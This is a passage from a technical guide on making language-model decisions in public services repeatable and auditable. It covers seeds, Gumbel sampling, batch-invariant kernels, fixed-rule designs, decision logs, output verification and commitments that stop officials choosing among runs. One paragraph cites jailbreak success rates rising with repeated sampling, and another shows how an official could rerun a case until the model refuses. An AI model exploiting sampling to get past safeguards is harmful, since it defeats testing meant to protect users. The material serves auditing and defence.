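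Disagreement among doctors also limits what we can fairly expect of a tool. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, had eight doctors sort 30 imaginary patients by heart risk. The doctors' agreement with an expert panel was 0.52 on weighted kappa, while the best of eleven models reached 0.69. Each model saw each version of a case only once, so the study doesn't establish whether the models would have repeated their answers.

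### A triage tool with two tolerances

Suppose a hospital's triage tool uses the same three levels as the urology study. One patient passed a small kidney stone yesterday and now feels well. The tool usually advises him to stay at home but sometimes offers a routine appointment. Either is reasonable, and the worst result is an unnecessary visit. Another patient is a teenager with sudden, severe pain from a twisted testicle. Surgeons have about six hours before the chance of saving it falls sharply, so he could lose the testicle if a run offers him a routine appointment.

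Each year the tool assesses 2,000 patients like the first and 500 emergencies like the second, and its flip rate is 5 percent in both groups. About 100 patients with minor problems get the less common advice, and about 25 people with emergencies are told to wait. If the supplier halves the flip rate for minor problems only, the total number of flips falls from 125 to 75. The tool looks 40 percent more consistent, but about 25 people with emergencies are still told to wait.

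The hospital should therefore set separate limits. It might accept a flip rate of 10 percent for minor problems but only 0.1 percent for emergencies, which would mean about one missed emergency every two years. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the 10 percent limit, 29 runs without a flip are enough. The 0.1 percent limit requires about 3,000 independent emergency runs without a miss, spread over many different cases, whereas the urology study had 75 emergency runs per chatbot.

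The limits have to depend on the patient's condition as well as the two levels of advice. It is harmless for the advice to vary between staying home and booking a routine appointment for the man with the kidney stone, but someone with painless blood in the urine needs an appointment every time because the bleeding can be the first sign of cancer.

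## Make the decision repeatable

A hospital that exceeds its limit for emergencies, or a benefit office whose decisions change too often between runs, has to make its system more consistent. The remedies range from settings that an operator can change in a minute to new software or a different division of work between the model and fixed rules. None of them removes every cause of variation, so it helps to find the cause first.

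### Greedy decoding and seeds

Greedy decoding needs no extra computation and removes the random draw. It doesn't remove the small shifts in the logits caused by server load, hardware and software, and it can change many decisions at once. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have the logits of the benefit case. Switching from a temperature of 1 to greedy decoding cuts refusals from about 269 to none. This is an improvement if all 1,000 are entitled to the benefit, but if none are, wrong decisions rise from about 731 to 1,000. The office should therefore retest accuracy before switching.

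An office may prefer to keep sampling, because greedy decoding can make long texts repetitive, as Joshi and colleagues note. It can then fix the seed, which makes the random draw repeatable. The seed doesn't control the logits, though, so a heavy server load can still change them enough to alter a close decision.

On a shared server, the draw itself can change too. If all the requests in a batch take their numbers from one generator, the benefit application might get the first number in one run and the ninth in the next. *LLM-42* describes how SGLang avoids this. The software calculates a separate random number u, between 0 and 1, for each possible token directly from the request's seed. It converts each u into a quantity called Gumbel noise, adds that to the token's logit and picks the highest total:

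noise = −ln(−ln u)

This gives each token exactly the probability that softmax would. Suppose the seed produces 0.3 for GRANT and 0.8 for REFUSE at temperature 1. The noise is −0.19 and 1.50, so the totals are 1.81 and 2.50, and the office refuses the claim. Every run with that seed adds the same noise, whatever else is in the batch. A small change in the logits can change the decision only if the totals are nearly tied.

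Using one seed for every application is a mistake. If each decision is a single word, every applicant gets the same draw. With a draw of 0.60, the office would grant all 1,000 claims in the example above, and with 0.80 it would refuse them all. Calculating the seed from the case number keeps each decision repeatable and gives applicants different draws. The office should fix that calculation in advance, since a clerk who can choose the seed can rerun a case until it gives the answer they want.

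### What commercial interfaces offer

An office that rents its model has only the controls the provider offers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes a seed setting that is still in beta. OpenAI promises a "best effort" and adds that "Determinism is not guaranteed." In 2023, OpenAI made much the same promise of "(mostly) consistent outputs" in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, which is now archived.

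OpenAI can also return a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration that ran the model. Answers may change when the fingerprint changes, but they can still differ between two runs with the same fingerprint because the other requests in the batch may have differed. Another option returns the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which would let the office spot a near-tie from a single run.

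Not every model supports these settings. The reference page covers models up to the GPT-5.1 generation, and OpenAI cautions on it that support can differ for newer reasoning models, so an office that uses GPT-6.2 should test each setting. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, the seed works only through the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, so an office that follows this advice may be unable to set a seed.

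Anthropic has removed temperature control from several models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can do the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. An office can't choose greedy decoding on a model that rejects the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also reason before every answer, which makes the text longer and gives two runs more chances to diverge.

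An error at least shows the office that its setting failed. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, warns that a temperature sent with a request to Claude Sonnet 5 has no effect and causes no error. Software between the office and the provider can also lose a setting. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) reports that its software library used to treat a temperature of 0 as missing and apply the default, which is close to 1. In the benefit case, the office would have refused about 27 percent of the time while believing it had turned sampling off.

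The office can check for this by running a nearly tied application 50 times at a temperature of 0 and 50 times at 1. If the two sets of answers vary about equally, the temperature setting probably isn't reaching the model.

It should also request a fixed model version by name. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 includes a date and refers to one version, while chat-latest is an alias that OpenAI points at whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to the alias on 24 November 2026, promises further updates and recommends the GPT-6.2 models for production use. An office that relied on the alias could unknowingly decide January's claims with one model and March's with another. Pinning a version prevents this until the provider withdraws that version, but outputs can still vary within it.

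### Batch-invariant kernels

An office that runs its own model can also control the arithmetic. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, has a setting that avoids operations whose results vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues warn that outputs can still differ with the setting on. A kernel may still add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

The simplest way to keep server load from affecting decisions is to process one application at a time with the prefix cache off. *LLM-42* dismisses this approach because it severely reduces how much work a server can do. That matters to a busy commercial service but may not to a public office. If the office decides 1,000 applications a day and each takes 20 seconds, a single server can finish them in about five and a half hours.

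A busier office needs batches, and batch-invariant kernels make them safe by fixing the order of addition. The change affects three operations:

- Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, which requires a sum over those numbers. The kernel has to calculate that sum in the same way even if a small batch leaves most of the GPU's cores idle.
- Matrix multiplication must use one way of dividing up its sums at every batch size. This usually means giving up the trick of splitting a long sum across idle cores.
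- Attention kernels may split their work into more pieces if the GPU has spare capacity. One common kernel, FlashAttention-3, becomes batch-invariant when the operator sets the number of pieces to one.

By January 2026, vLLM and SGLang had adopted batch-invariant computation, using either Thinking Machines Lab's kernels or their own. *LLM-42* measured its overhead in SGLang with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

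| Measurement | Ordinary mode | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 11 requests at once | 931 | 415 |
| Median response time, 12 requests a second | 2.15 seconds | 4.64 seconds |
| Median response time, 18 requests a second | 2.84 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Time within which 99% of responses finished, 18 requests a second | 17.4 seconds | 71.1 seconds |

When the researchers submitted all the requests at the start, deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second, depending on the workload. An office would need about 1.3 to 1.6 times as many servers to do the same work.

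Much of the slowdown comes from matrix multiplication. In one test, the standard kernel reached 527 trillion operations a second and the batch-invariant one 194 trillion, a drop of 63 percent. The batch-invariant normalisation kernel from Thinking Machines Lab was up to 50 percent slower than the standard one, and a simpler version in SGLang took up to seven times as long.

These figures may overstate the long-term slowdown. They come from the developers of a competing method, who tested a pre-release version of SGLang. The slower matrix kernel also didn't use newer GPU features that the standard kernel did, so better engineering could narrow the gap. But someone has to write and maintain these kernels as hardware and models change, and the kernels keep the result the same only if the type and number of GPUs don't change.

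### Higher precision and different numbers of processors

Float32 shrinks rounding errors from any source, including a change of hardware, but it roughly doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which needs 34 percent less memory than full float32, and released it as an add-on for vLLM. LayerCast stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts each one to float32 just before the multiplication that needs it, so only a small part of the model is in the larger format at any moment.

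They tested LayerCast with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 500 mathematics problems. Fewer than 3.4 percent of the outputs diverged between batch sizes and GPU configurations, compared with nearly all in bfloat16. It is harder to tell whether LayerCast is as steady as full float32, because the paper gives float32's divergence rate as 2.2 percent in one place and 5.8 percent in another. LayerCast still runs every calculation in float32, so much of the extra running time will probably remain. Some outputs can still diverge, so LayerCast is no use to an auditor who needs identical bits every time.

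A model that runs on several GPUs needs a further safeguard because the GPUs have to combine their partial sums. The traditional method passes the sums around a ring and adds them in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. According to *LLM-42*, operators can instead use a newer NVIDIA method that adds the sums in a consistent order, or a tree-based method with fixed settings, which is slower than the ring.

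This keeps results stable as long as the number of GPUs stays the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* goes further, with kernels that give identical bits on different numbers of GPUs. A fixed tree of additions shows how that is possible. Suppose a sum has eight parts:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

Two GPUs can each calculate one half, or four GPUs can each calculate one pair. As long as the GPUs combine their results according to the brackets, each addition has the same inputs and rounds in the same way. Such kernels would help an office that expects to move its model to a larger machine, but its results could still change if it switched to a different type of GPU.

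### Decode, verify and roll back

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, was designed to avoid this. It generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks several tokens at once with a fixed calculation before releasing them.

Suppose the office's letter begins "The", and the fast kernels continue with "claimant's income varies". The check recalculates all these positions in a single pass. It also produces "claimant's", but then "earnings" instead of "income". The system keeps "claimant's earnings", throws away the rest and resumes from there. If all three words had matched, the system would have kept them and added the next word from the check. Each check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

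This works because the check always handles the same number of tokens. Most GPU kernels change their order of addition only when the shape of the input changes, so a fixed shape gives a fixed order. If the text ends early, the system adds dummy tokens to reach that number. It also overwrites the intermediate results stored by the fast kernels with those from the check. Otherwise, small errors in the stored results could affect later words even though all the earlier words had passed. The initial reading of the prompt needs no check because the system doesn't batch it with other prompts.

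Checking only a few tokens at a time wastes GPU capacity, while checking many means discarding more text after a mismatch. In one test, recalculation added 7 percent to the work with 32 tokens per check and 46 percent with 256. The developers solve this by checking short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

With 11 requests, one of which had to be repeatable, the system produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 in ordinary mode and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request had to be repeatable, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 percent slower on the other. In the worst of these tests, it recalculated 11 percent of the tokens.

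But *LLM-42* is a prototype. Each check briefly pauses all the requests on the server, and requests can't share a prefix cache. *LLM-42* reports repeatable results with three other models and on up to four GPUs, but it measures speed with only one small model. The check also depends on its kernels, so an upgrade or a new type of GPU could change the text.

### Let fixed rules decide

All these methods try to make the model give the same output. An office can instead limit what the output affects. The model reads the documents and extracts facts, and a fixed program applies the benefit rules to those facts. If one run describes the applicant's earnings as "irregular" and another describes them as "modest", the decision is still the same, provided both runs extract the same amount.

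*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) develops this idea into a general design. The model can vary within a bounded stage of the work, but its output has no official effect until it passes an exit check. Before the run, the operator chooses which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet, and the model can't change either. Two results count as equivalent if they match on those properties. For the benefit office, the properties might be income, residence and household size, and the wording of the model's notes would not matter.

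The exit check is reliable only if the values it tests are correct. Suppose the office pays the benefit to people with a gross income below €1,200 a month, and an applicant's payslip shows gross pay of €1,450 and net pay of €1,180. In seventeen runs out of twenty, the model mistakenly extracts the net figure and the program returns GRANT. In the other three, it extracts the gross figure and the program returns REFUSE. The rule is deterministic, but the decision still varies, and the more common decision is wrong.

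An exit check that only requires the amount to appear on the payslip would accept either gross or net pay. A better check would make the model extract gross pay, deductions and net pay, and confirm that gross minus deductions equals net. If the model swapped gross and net, the amounts would not add up and the case would go to an officer.

Mandl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, a model writes code that rejects invalid bank account numbers. Two versions of the code pass every test, but one could accept lowercase letters and the other reject them, because nobody specified how to handle them. They treat differences between acceptable results as a question of robustness, which an operator can improve by giving the model less freedom, moving more steps into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review.

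Mandl and colleagues also suggest that the design works best when a result is easier to check than to produce and the office can undo its effects. It's easy to check an income figure against a payslip, but much harder to check whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job, because the checker would have to make the same judgment again. If a result is hard to check and its effects are irreversible, they recommend human approval or no language model at all. Having a second model do the check wouldn't settle the matter, since its verdict could vary too.

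The most extreme version of this approach removes the model from individual decisions. Mandl and colleagues describe a method called Compiled AI, in which a model helps write a program, people or tests validate it, and only the program runs afterwards. The benefit office could use a model to turn its regulations into code and then apply the same code to everyone, but it would still need some other way to read payslips and letters.

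The main drawback is the work of writing the rules and checks, and some laws can't be turned into rules or checks because they leave too much to an official's judgment. The evidence is also thin. Mandl and colleagues have not tested their guidelines, but they cite Dhage's measurements of repeated agent runs on regulated tasks. In those runs, restricting the agent's steps, forcing its choice of tools and validating its output had mixed effects on reproducibility. Most configurations became fully reproducible only when the system also checked the format of the agent's plan before the agent called any tools.

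Fixed rules and deterministic arithmetic can be used together. *LLM-42* can stop server load from changing the extracted income, but not a live register from returning a different figure. An exit check can catch some errors from either source, but it can't ensure that a second run extracts the same facts.

### The objection to deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues object to making deterministic inference the norm, because a single fixed answer hides the range of answers a model might give. Testers may then miss rare failures, and the model may lose the benefit of trying several lines of reasoning.

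Joshi and colleagues' strongest argument is about rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question in 1 percent of runs, 16 independent samples have a 15 percent chance of including at least one. A greedy test uses only the model's top choice, so it could miss the risk entirely. In their figures for attempts to make models misbehave, the success rate for Llama-3.1-8B rises from 6 percent under greedy decoding to 32 percent with eight samples. The caption describes these results as simulations, though, so they illustrate the argument more than they prove it.

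This argument is a reason to sample widely in testing, which the office can do while still making its real decisions repeatable. Suppose the benefit office's model ignores medical evidence in 1 percent of sampled runs. If the office also samples its real decisions, the model will ignore medical evidence for about 100 of every 10,000 similar applicants. Under greedy decoding, the error may never occur on the files the office tested, but it could become the most likely output for an applicant who words the same facts differently. The office should therefore test many samples and many wordings, and also test under the exact settings it will use for real decisions.

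Joshi and colleagues' case for using several lines of reasoning is a weaker objection to determinism. They compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten sampled answers on language tasks. When they reworded the tasks, Claude kept 85 to 91 percent of its original accuracy with voting and 79 to 82 percent with greedy decoding. But voting used ten attempts at each question, so the comparison doesn't show that unpredictability helped. An office could run the model with ten fixed seeds and take the majority answer. If the model's arithmetic were deterministic, the office would get the same vote every time.

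Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that deterministic modes are essential for debugging and for checking whether an update has changed a system's behaviour. A public office has another reason to use them. An applicant who challenges a refusal needs to know how the system handled her own file, and she can't learn that from a distribution of possible answers.

### Matching the remedy to the setting

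| Setting | Remedy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model that accepts a temperature | Temperature zero and a pinned version, with a test that the setting works | Server load and hardware can still change close decisions |
| Rented model without temperature control | Extract facts with the model and decide by fixed rules | The extracted facts may differ between runs |
| Own server, few cases | Greedy decoding, one case at a time, no prefix cache | A change of hardware or software |
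| Own server, heavy traffic, every answer must repeat | Batch-invariant kernels | Slower service, and a change in the type or number of GPUs |
| Own server, only some answers must repeat | *LLM-42* | An unproven prototype that pauses other requests |
| Model that moves between types of GPU | Float32 or LayerCast | A small share of long outputs still diverge |
| Model that moves between numbers of GPUs | Kernels with the same order of addition on any number | A change in the type of GPU |
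| Decision that follows clear legal rules | Fixed rules with an exit check | Misread facts that pass the check |
| Testing before release | Many samples and reworded cases, plus runs under the real settings | Failures too rare for the test to find |

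## Record each decision so that it can be replayed and challenged

An office that can repeat its decisions today may not be able to next year, after it has replaced its GPUs or its supplier has withdrawn the model. An applicant who challenges a refusal then depends on what the office saved when it decided her claim. The AI Act doesn't specify most of what a log must contain. *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the Act for engineers, therefore advises organisations to decide what to log based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. A benefit system's log should at least contain enough information for the office to answer an appeal.

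### What to save

| What to save | Why | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text the model received: application, system prompt (the office's standing instructions) and retrieved documents | Any change gives the model a different case | No replay |
| Tool results, with the time of each | A live register may have changed since | No replay if the model used tools |
| Model version, including any compression | Another version may decide differently | No replay |
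| Temperature and other sampling settings | They determine the probabilities | No replay, only guesswork |
| Seed, and how the software uses it | It fixes the random draw | No replay of a sampled decision, but no loss under greedy decoding |
| Output tokens | They are what a rerun has to match | Nothing to compare |
| The rule that turned the output into a decision | The office may have changed it | No check of the last step |
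| The most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities | They reveal near-ties | Replay works, but a mismatch is hard to interpret |
| Software versions, GPU type and number, number format | They affect rounding | Usually only the bit-exact match is lost |
| Server load and cache use, unless the arithmetic is batch-invariant | They affect rounding | Usually only the bit-exact match is lost |
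| What the human reviewer saw and did | The final decision may be theirs | No way to tell who decided, or on what basis |

A rerun usually reaches the same decision even if the record omits the hardware and server details, unless the possible outcomes for the claim were nearly tied. Zhang and Chu's tests showed that compressing the model has a larger effect, so an office should treat a compressed copy as a different model.

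*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) sets out twelve requirements for the records of AI agents. Nobody has tried them in a live system yet, but two of them address problems that are easy to miss. If the software takes its random numbers in sequence from a single generator, a rerun that adds or skips a step gives every later step a different number. Mahale proposes calculating each number from the identifiers of the case, the step and the run. This takes no extra work if engineers include it when they design the system, but they can't add it to old decisions. The office should also label each tool by whether it is safe to run again, because a rerun that looks up an address is harmless but one that calls the payment tool could pay someone twice.

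The office also has to link the files to one another. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. An AI auditor that received the files sorted by stage, with links between them, could replay all 44 decisions. When it received the same files unsorted, it found 43 percent of the requested evidence and could replay none. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so a patient person might have done better with the unsorted files, but an official with a deadline works under a similar limit. If a supplier holds part of the record, that part needs the same case number as the office's files.

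The record also needs protection from tampering. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite to describe events that never happened. A digital signature reveals later changes, but *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) warns that it doesn't show that the log was complete or true when it was signed. For example, logging software can lose its last entries in a crash. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping such gaps visible, so that investigators don't take a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened.

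### Three kinds of rerun

Reading back means taking the model's stored answer and rerunning only the rest of the system, as Chejarla's system allows. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that returns the recorded response when a rerun sends the model a request that matches a recorded one. A strict mode also catches steps that could vary for other reasons, such as reading the current time. A successful strict replay proves only that the program around the model is reproducible, although the paper calls it a proof that the run is reproducible. The benefit office could use reading back to check that the answer REFUSE led to the refusal letter, or to find that its software had misread GRANT, but not to check whether the model really wrote REFUSE.

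Re-executing means running the model again with the recorded input, settings and seed. If the new answer matches the saved one, the record is faithful, but the refusal may still have been wrong. If the model confused gross and net pay in January, it will probably do so again in the re-run.

A match on a single word is also weak evidence. If the office had saved the wrong seed, a rerun of the benefit case would still give REFUSE 27 percent of the time. An exact match on a 300-word letter is much less likely to happen by chance.

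Rounding alone can reverse a near-tie, so a different result on replay doesn't show that anyone tampered with the record. The auditor has to check whether the difference is too large for rounding to explain.

Drawing new runs means running the same model on the same input with new seeds. If 17 of 20 new runs grant the claim, the applicant learns that the original refusal was unlikely, but not how it came about. The runs aren't evidence of cheating, since fair sampling would sometimes produce a refusal too.

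Re-running a decision with the same seed but one fact changed can also help an auditor test what caused a refusal. In the earlier example of Gumbel noise, GRANT had a total of 1.81 and REFUSE 2.50. If correcting the applicant's earnings raises the logit for GRANT by 1.0, its total becomes 2.81 and her application is granted. Because the random draw is the same in both runs, the correction must have changed the result. If the correction raises the logit by only 0.5, she is still refused, although her chance of success has risen from 73 to 82 percent. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the fact was irrelevant. Mahale found the same problem in an artificial four-step process. With the random numbers held fixed, changing the step that mattered most had no effect on the outcome in about one run in ten.

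### Check an output despite numerical noise

An auditor who can't reproduce the original arithmetic needs a way to tell harmless rounding from a wrong model or an altered answer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed one for systems that sample with Gumbel noise:

1. The auditor puts the recorded input and output through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the text again, and one mismatch can't send the rest of the comparison down a different path.
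2. At each position, the auditor calculates the noise from the recorded seed, adds it to the logits and finds the token with the highest total.
3. If that is the recorded token, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the highest total minus the recorded token's total, up to a fixed maximum.
4. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from runs known to be correct.

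Suppose the office recorded GRANT for the case with totals of 1.81 and 2.50. The score, which is the gap between the totals, is 0.69. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's float16 test, rounding never reversed a gap of more than 0.05, so the auditor should look for another explanation, such as a wrong seed. If the score were 0.01, rounding could explain the result.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider had used the right settings, over 98 percent of tokens matched the auditor's. Counting matches isn't a good test, however, because a slightly wrong configuration often matched on more than 95 percent. The size of the gaps is more informative. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above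 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Smaller changes took more text to detect. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the method typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the provider had stored intermediate results in a coarser 8-bit format. For the largest model, the standard average could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when the auditor had to allow for different types of GPU. This is a good reason to record both hardware and software.

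A 1 percent false-alarm rate produces about 10 alarms in 1,000 checks of correct output. If only one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, nearly all the alarms will be false. An alarm should start an investigation, but it doesn't prove misconduct.

The method is also better at testing a service than at testing a single decision. To collect 5,000 tokens, an auditor would have to combine about 17 letters of 300 tokens each. The result could show that the supplier had used the wrong settings without showing whether they affected a particular applicant. If only one word is in dispute, the auditor can check that word's score, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that single tokens usually carry too little information for a reliable verdict.

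They also developed a second method, which saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. It detects 4-bit compression from just two tokens and doesn't need the seed. But a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest office could type REFUSE itself, run the text through the model and get a valid fingerprint.

### Stop the office from choosing among runs

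None of these checks shows how many times the office ran the case. Suppose an official wants to refuse the benefit case and runs it at temperature 1 until it returns REFUSE. The chance of at least one refusal is 79 percent in five runs and 96 percent in ten (1 − 0.73¹⁰). If the official saves only the refusal and its seed, an auditor who re-executes the decision will get REFUSE every time and find no fault in the record.

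Researchers face the same temptation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who changes the prompt and settings until a result becomes statistically significant. Other people can then reproduce the result, even though it was selected. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined studies in which models label text. In 94.4 percent of cases where no real difference existed, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. An office that fixes its seeds can still select a result by changing the prompt.

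Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The office uses a formula to turn a file into a short code, which it publishes. Nobody can work out the file from the code. When the office later discloses the file and a key, anyone can check that the file is the one the office committed to.

They also recommend building the seed from several sources, so that no one party controls it. The benefit office could apply their ideas like this:

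1. Before it accepts applications, the office commits to its prompt, model, settings and a secret random number.
2. When an application arrives, it gets a permanent case number. The applicant may add a random number of her own.
3. The office completes the input, commits to it and gives the applicant a receipt.
4. At a time fixed in advance, an independent service publishes a new random number. The US standards institute NIST runs one such service, called a beacon.
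5. The office calculates the seed from all these numbers, runs the case once and saves the result.

If the applicant appeals, the office opens its commitments to an auditor, who recalculates the seed and reruns the case. The office could still have run the case with many other seeds, but it can't pass off any of those runs as the official one.

Kroll and colleagues designed a similar scheme for the US green card lottery. The lottery's own software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw, and programming errors led to incorrect results in 2012.

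The protection fails if the office can alter the input after it learns the seed. If the model writes out its reasoning before deciding, one extra space in the input can change that reasoning and, in effect, give the office a new draw. The office therefore has to commit to the complete input before the beacon number appears.

Even then, the office might prepare many versions of the file. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving how a model produced its output, warns that someone who registers many candidates before the random number appears can still choose among them afterwards. The office would have a similar choice if it could pick which past beacon number to use. An outside register should therefore accept only one commitment per case, and the receipt should specify the beacon number that will apply. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026)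 describes a tool with two of the necessary parts, independent timestamps and receipts that people can verify offline, although it is designed to sample data for audits.

Kroll and colleagues identify two more loopholes. If each case takes the next number from a known sequence, an official can reorder the cases to give favoured applicants the best draws. Calculating the seed from a permanent case number prevents this. An official could also insert fake entries, which in the benefit office might be copies of the same application under different case numbers. The applicant's receipt shows which case number is hers.

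In nearly tied cases, the official could also run the same input with the same seed at different times of day until a change in server load reversed the result. Batch-invariant arithmetic would largely prevent this. So would a rule that the first completed run counts, if an outside party logs every run.

A commitment does not help the applicant if the office leaves her medical report out of the file before it commits. She can discover the omission only by seeing the input, so the office should give her a copy of the input with the receipt.

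### Withdrawn models and secret ones

An office that runs an openly available model can keep a copy. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and one with 235 billion takes about 470. To replay a decision, the office also needs the software it used at the time and a compatible GPU.

If a provider withdraws a rented model, the office can no longer rerun the decisions it made with that model. It can still read the stored answers and use any probabilities it saved to see which cases were close. It can't obtain those probabilities later, so it should save them from the start. Its contract should also require the provider to keep the model available for as long as people can appeal.

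Kroll and colleagues note that a court may assume the worst about evidence that someone has destroyed. This may not help an applicant whose case depends on a withdrawn model. Under the US federal rule they cite, a court may make that assumption about electronic evidence only if a party meant to deprive the other side of it, so an office that failed to plan ahead might avoid it. A new decision that doesn't depend on the old model would help the applicant more.

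Both of Karvonen and colleagues' methods need the model itself, which providers often keep secret. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other methods also require access that hosted services don't give. Its own method uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that customers can see and secret material held by a trusted auditor. It tests only whether the provider substituted another model, and an applicant may want to know much more than that.

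A provider can also prove something about a model without revealing it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its model, which stays private during the audit. The audit distinguishes a substitute model, which shifts the logits systematically, from rounding errors, which vary from run to run. Kroll and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a committed model and input produced a committed answer without disclosing any of them. Such proofs have been very slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters. Until such methods are routine, an office can ask for an independent expert to inspect the model under a duty of confidentiality, which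 is simpler.

### Personal data and storage

A replayable record contains the model's full input, which may include the applicant's health, income and family circumstances. The office can't black out her diagnosis afterwards and still replay the decision, because the redacted text is a different input. Before the run, it can remove details the model doesn't need, then save exactly what remains. It can also encrypt the record, limit who may open it and log each access.

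Commitments help here too, because the office can publish them without revealing the file. Each commitment should use a secret key. Without one, anyone could calculate the codes for GRANT and REFUSE and see which matches the published code. When the retention period ends, the office can delete the file and the key, but it should take legal advice on whether the commitment that remains counts as personal data. Mahale recommends keeping logs for ten years but does not resolve the conflict with the GDPR's limits on storage.

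Storage depends mainly on how many probabilities the office saves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, saving all of them takes 200 kilobytes for each token of output. An office that decides 1,000 applications a day, with 1,000 tokens of output each, would need 200 gigabytes a day. Saving only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, at eight bytes each, would take 160 megabytes a day. Those 20 are enough to identify near-ties, although Mahale's most precise methods for tracing causes need fuller information.

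Setting up the logs need not take much work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports that one company installed an open-source logging system in about 32 person-hours. The system let the company's engineers trace what happened in each call to a model, but it identified only the customer organisation, not the person who had checked the result. To fix this, the company would have had to change how people logged in, which might have raised privacy concerns.

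### The human part of the decision

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this kind of omission is a general weakness. Ordinary logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures occur in the interaction between the system and the people who use it. For example, an officer may think her job is to check the spelling of a letter, while her manager believes she is reviewing the decision. The paper proposes recording when authority changes hands, the system's intended and actual roles, when people checked its work, how they corrected mistakes, and who made the final decision.

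*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why even an unaltered log may not be enough to settle a legal question. To establish whether a person could have intervened in a decision, an investigator has to know whether that person had the authority and enough time to stop it, and a line that reads "approved, 10:42" shows neither. The paper argues that logs without this information don't satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work shared between people and AI, but the law doesn't clearly say so. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a court case, so the benefits are untested, though the practical point is still a good one.

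Suppose an officer opened a 40-page file at 10:41 and approved the refusal a minute later. The times alone don't prove she was careless, because she may have read the file the day before. Her screen showed the model's answer and a short summary, but not the medical report. The office should record what the screen showed, which documents she opened, whether she could overrule the model, and what she changed and why. It must also avoid turning the log into surveillance of its staff, so it should record what she saw and did on this case but not every keystroke.

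### Answer a challenge to the refusal

In the earlier example, the office refused a claim on 10 January and the applicant objected on 9 February. The office can proceed as follows.

1. Suspend deletion and retrieve the whole record, including the supplier's part. If something essential is missing, tell the applicant and go straight to step 8.
2. Check the record against the signatures, the commitments and the applicant's receipt. A file that doesn't match needs a separate investigation, but the appeal shouldn't wait for it.
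3. Give the applicant the input, the reasons and an account of what the model and the officer each did. Ask her what is wrong or missing. She may spot an old payslip that no technical check would question.
4. Read back the stored answer through the rule that applied in January. If the rule should have granted the claim, correct the decision now.
5. Re-execute the run with the saved tool results, the recorded seed and all outgoing actions switched off, so that the rerun can't send another letter or change a payment.
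6. If the result differs, look at the first token that changed and how close the alternatives were. A near-tie suggests numerical noise. A large gap suggests a wrong model, setting or seed, or an altered record.
7. Draw new runs with fresh seeds to find out how likely a refusal was, and put all of them in the file, including those that favour the applicant.
8. Give the case to an officer who took no part in the refusal and has the power to grant the claim. She should read the application and the applicant's objections, and reach a provisional view before she sees the model's answer or the reruns. Then she decides, and records her reasons and the evidence she used.
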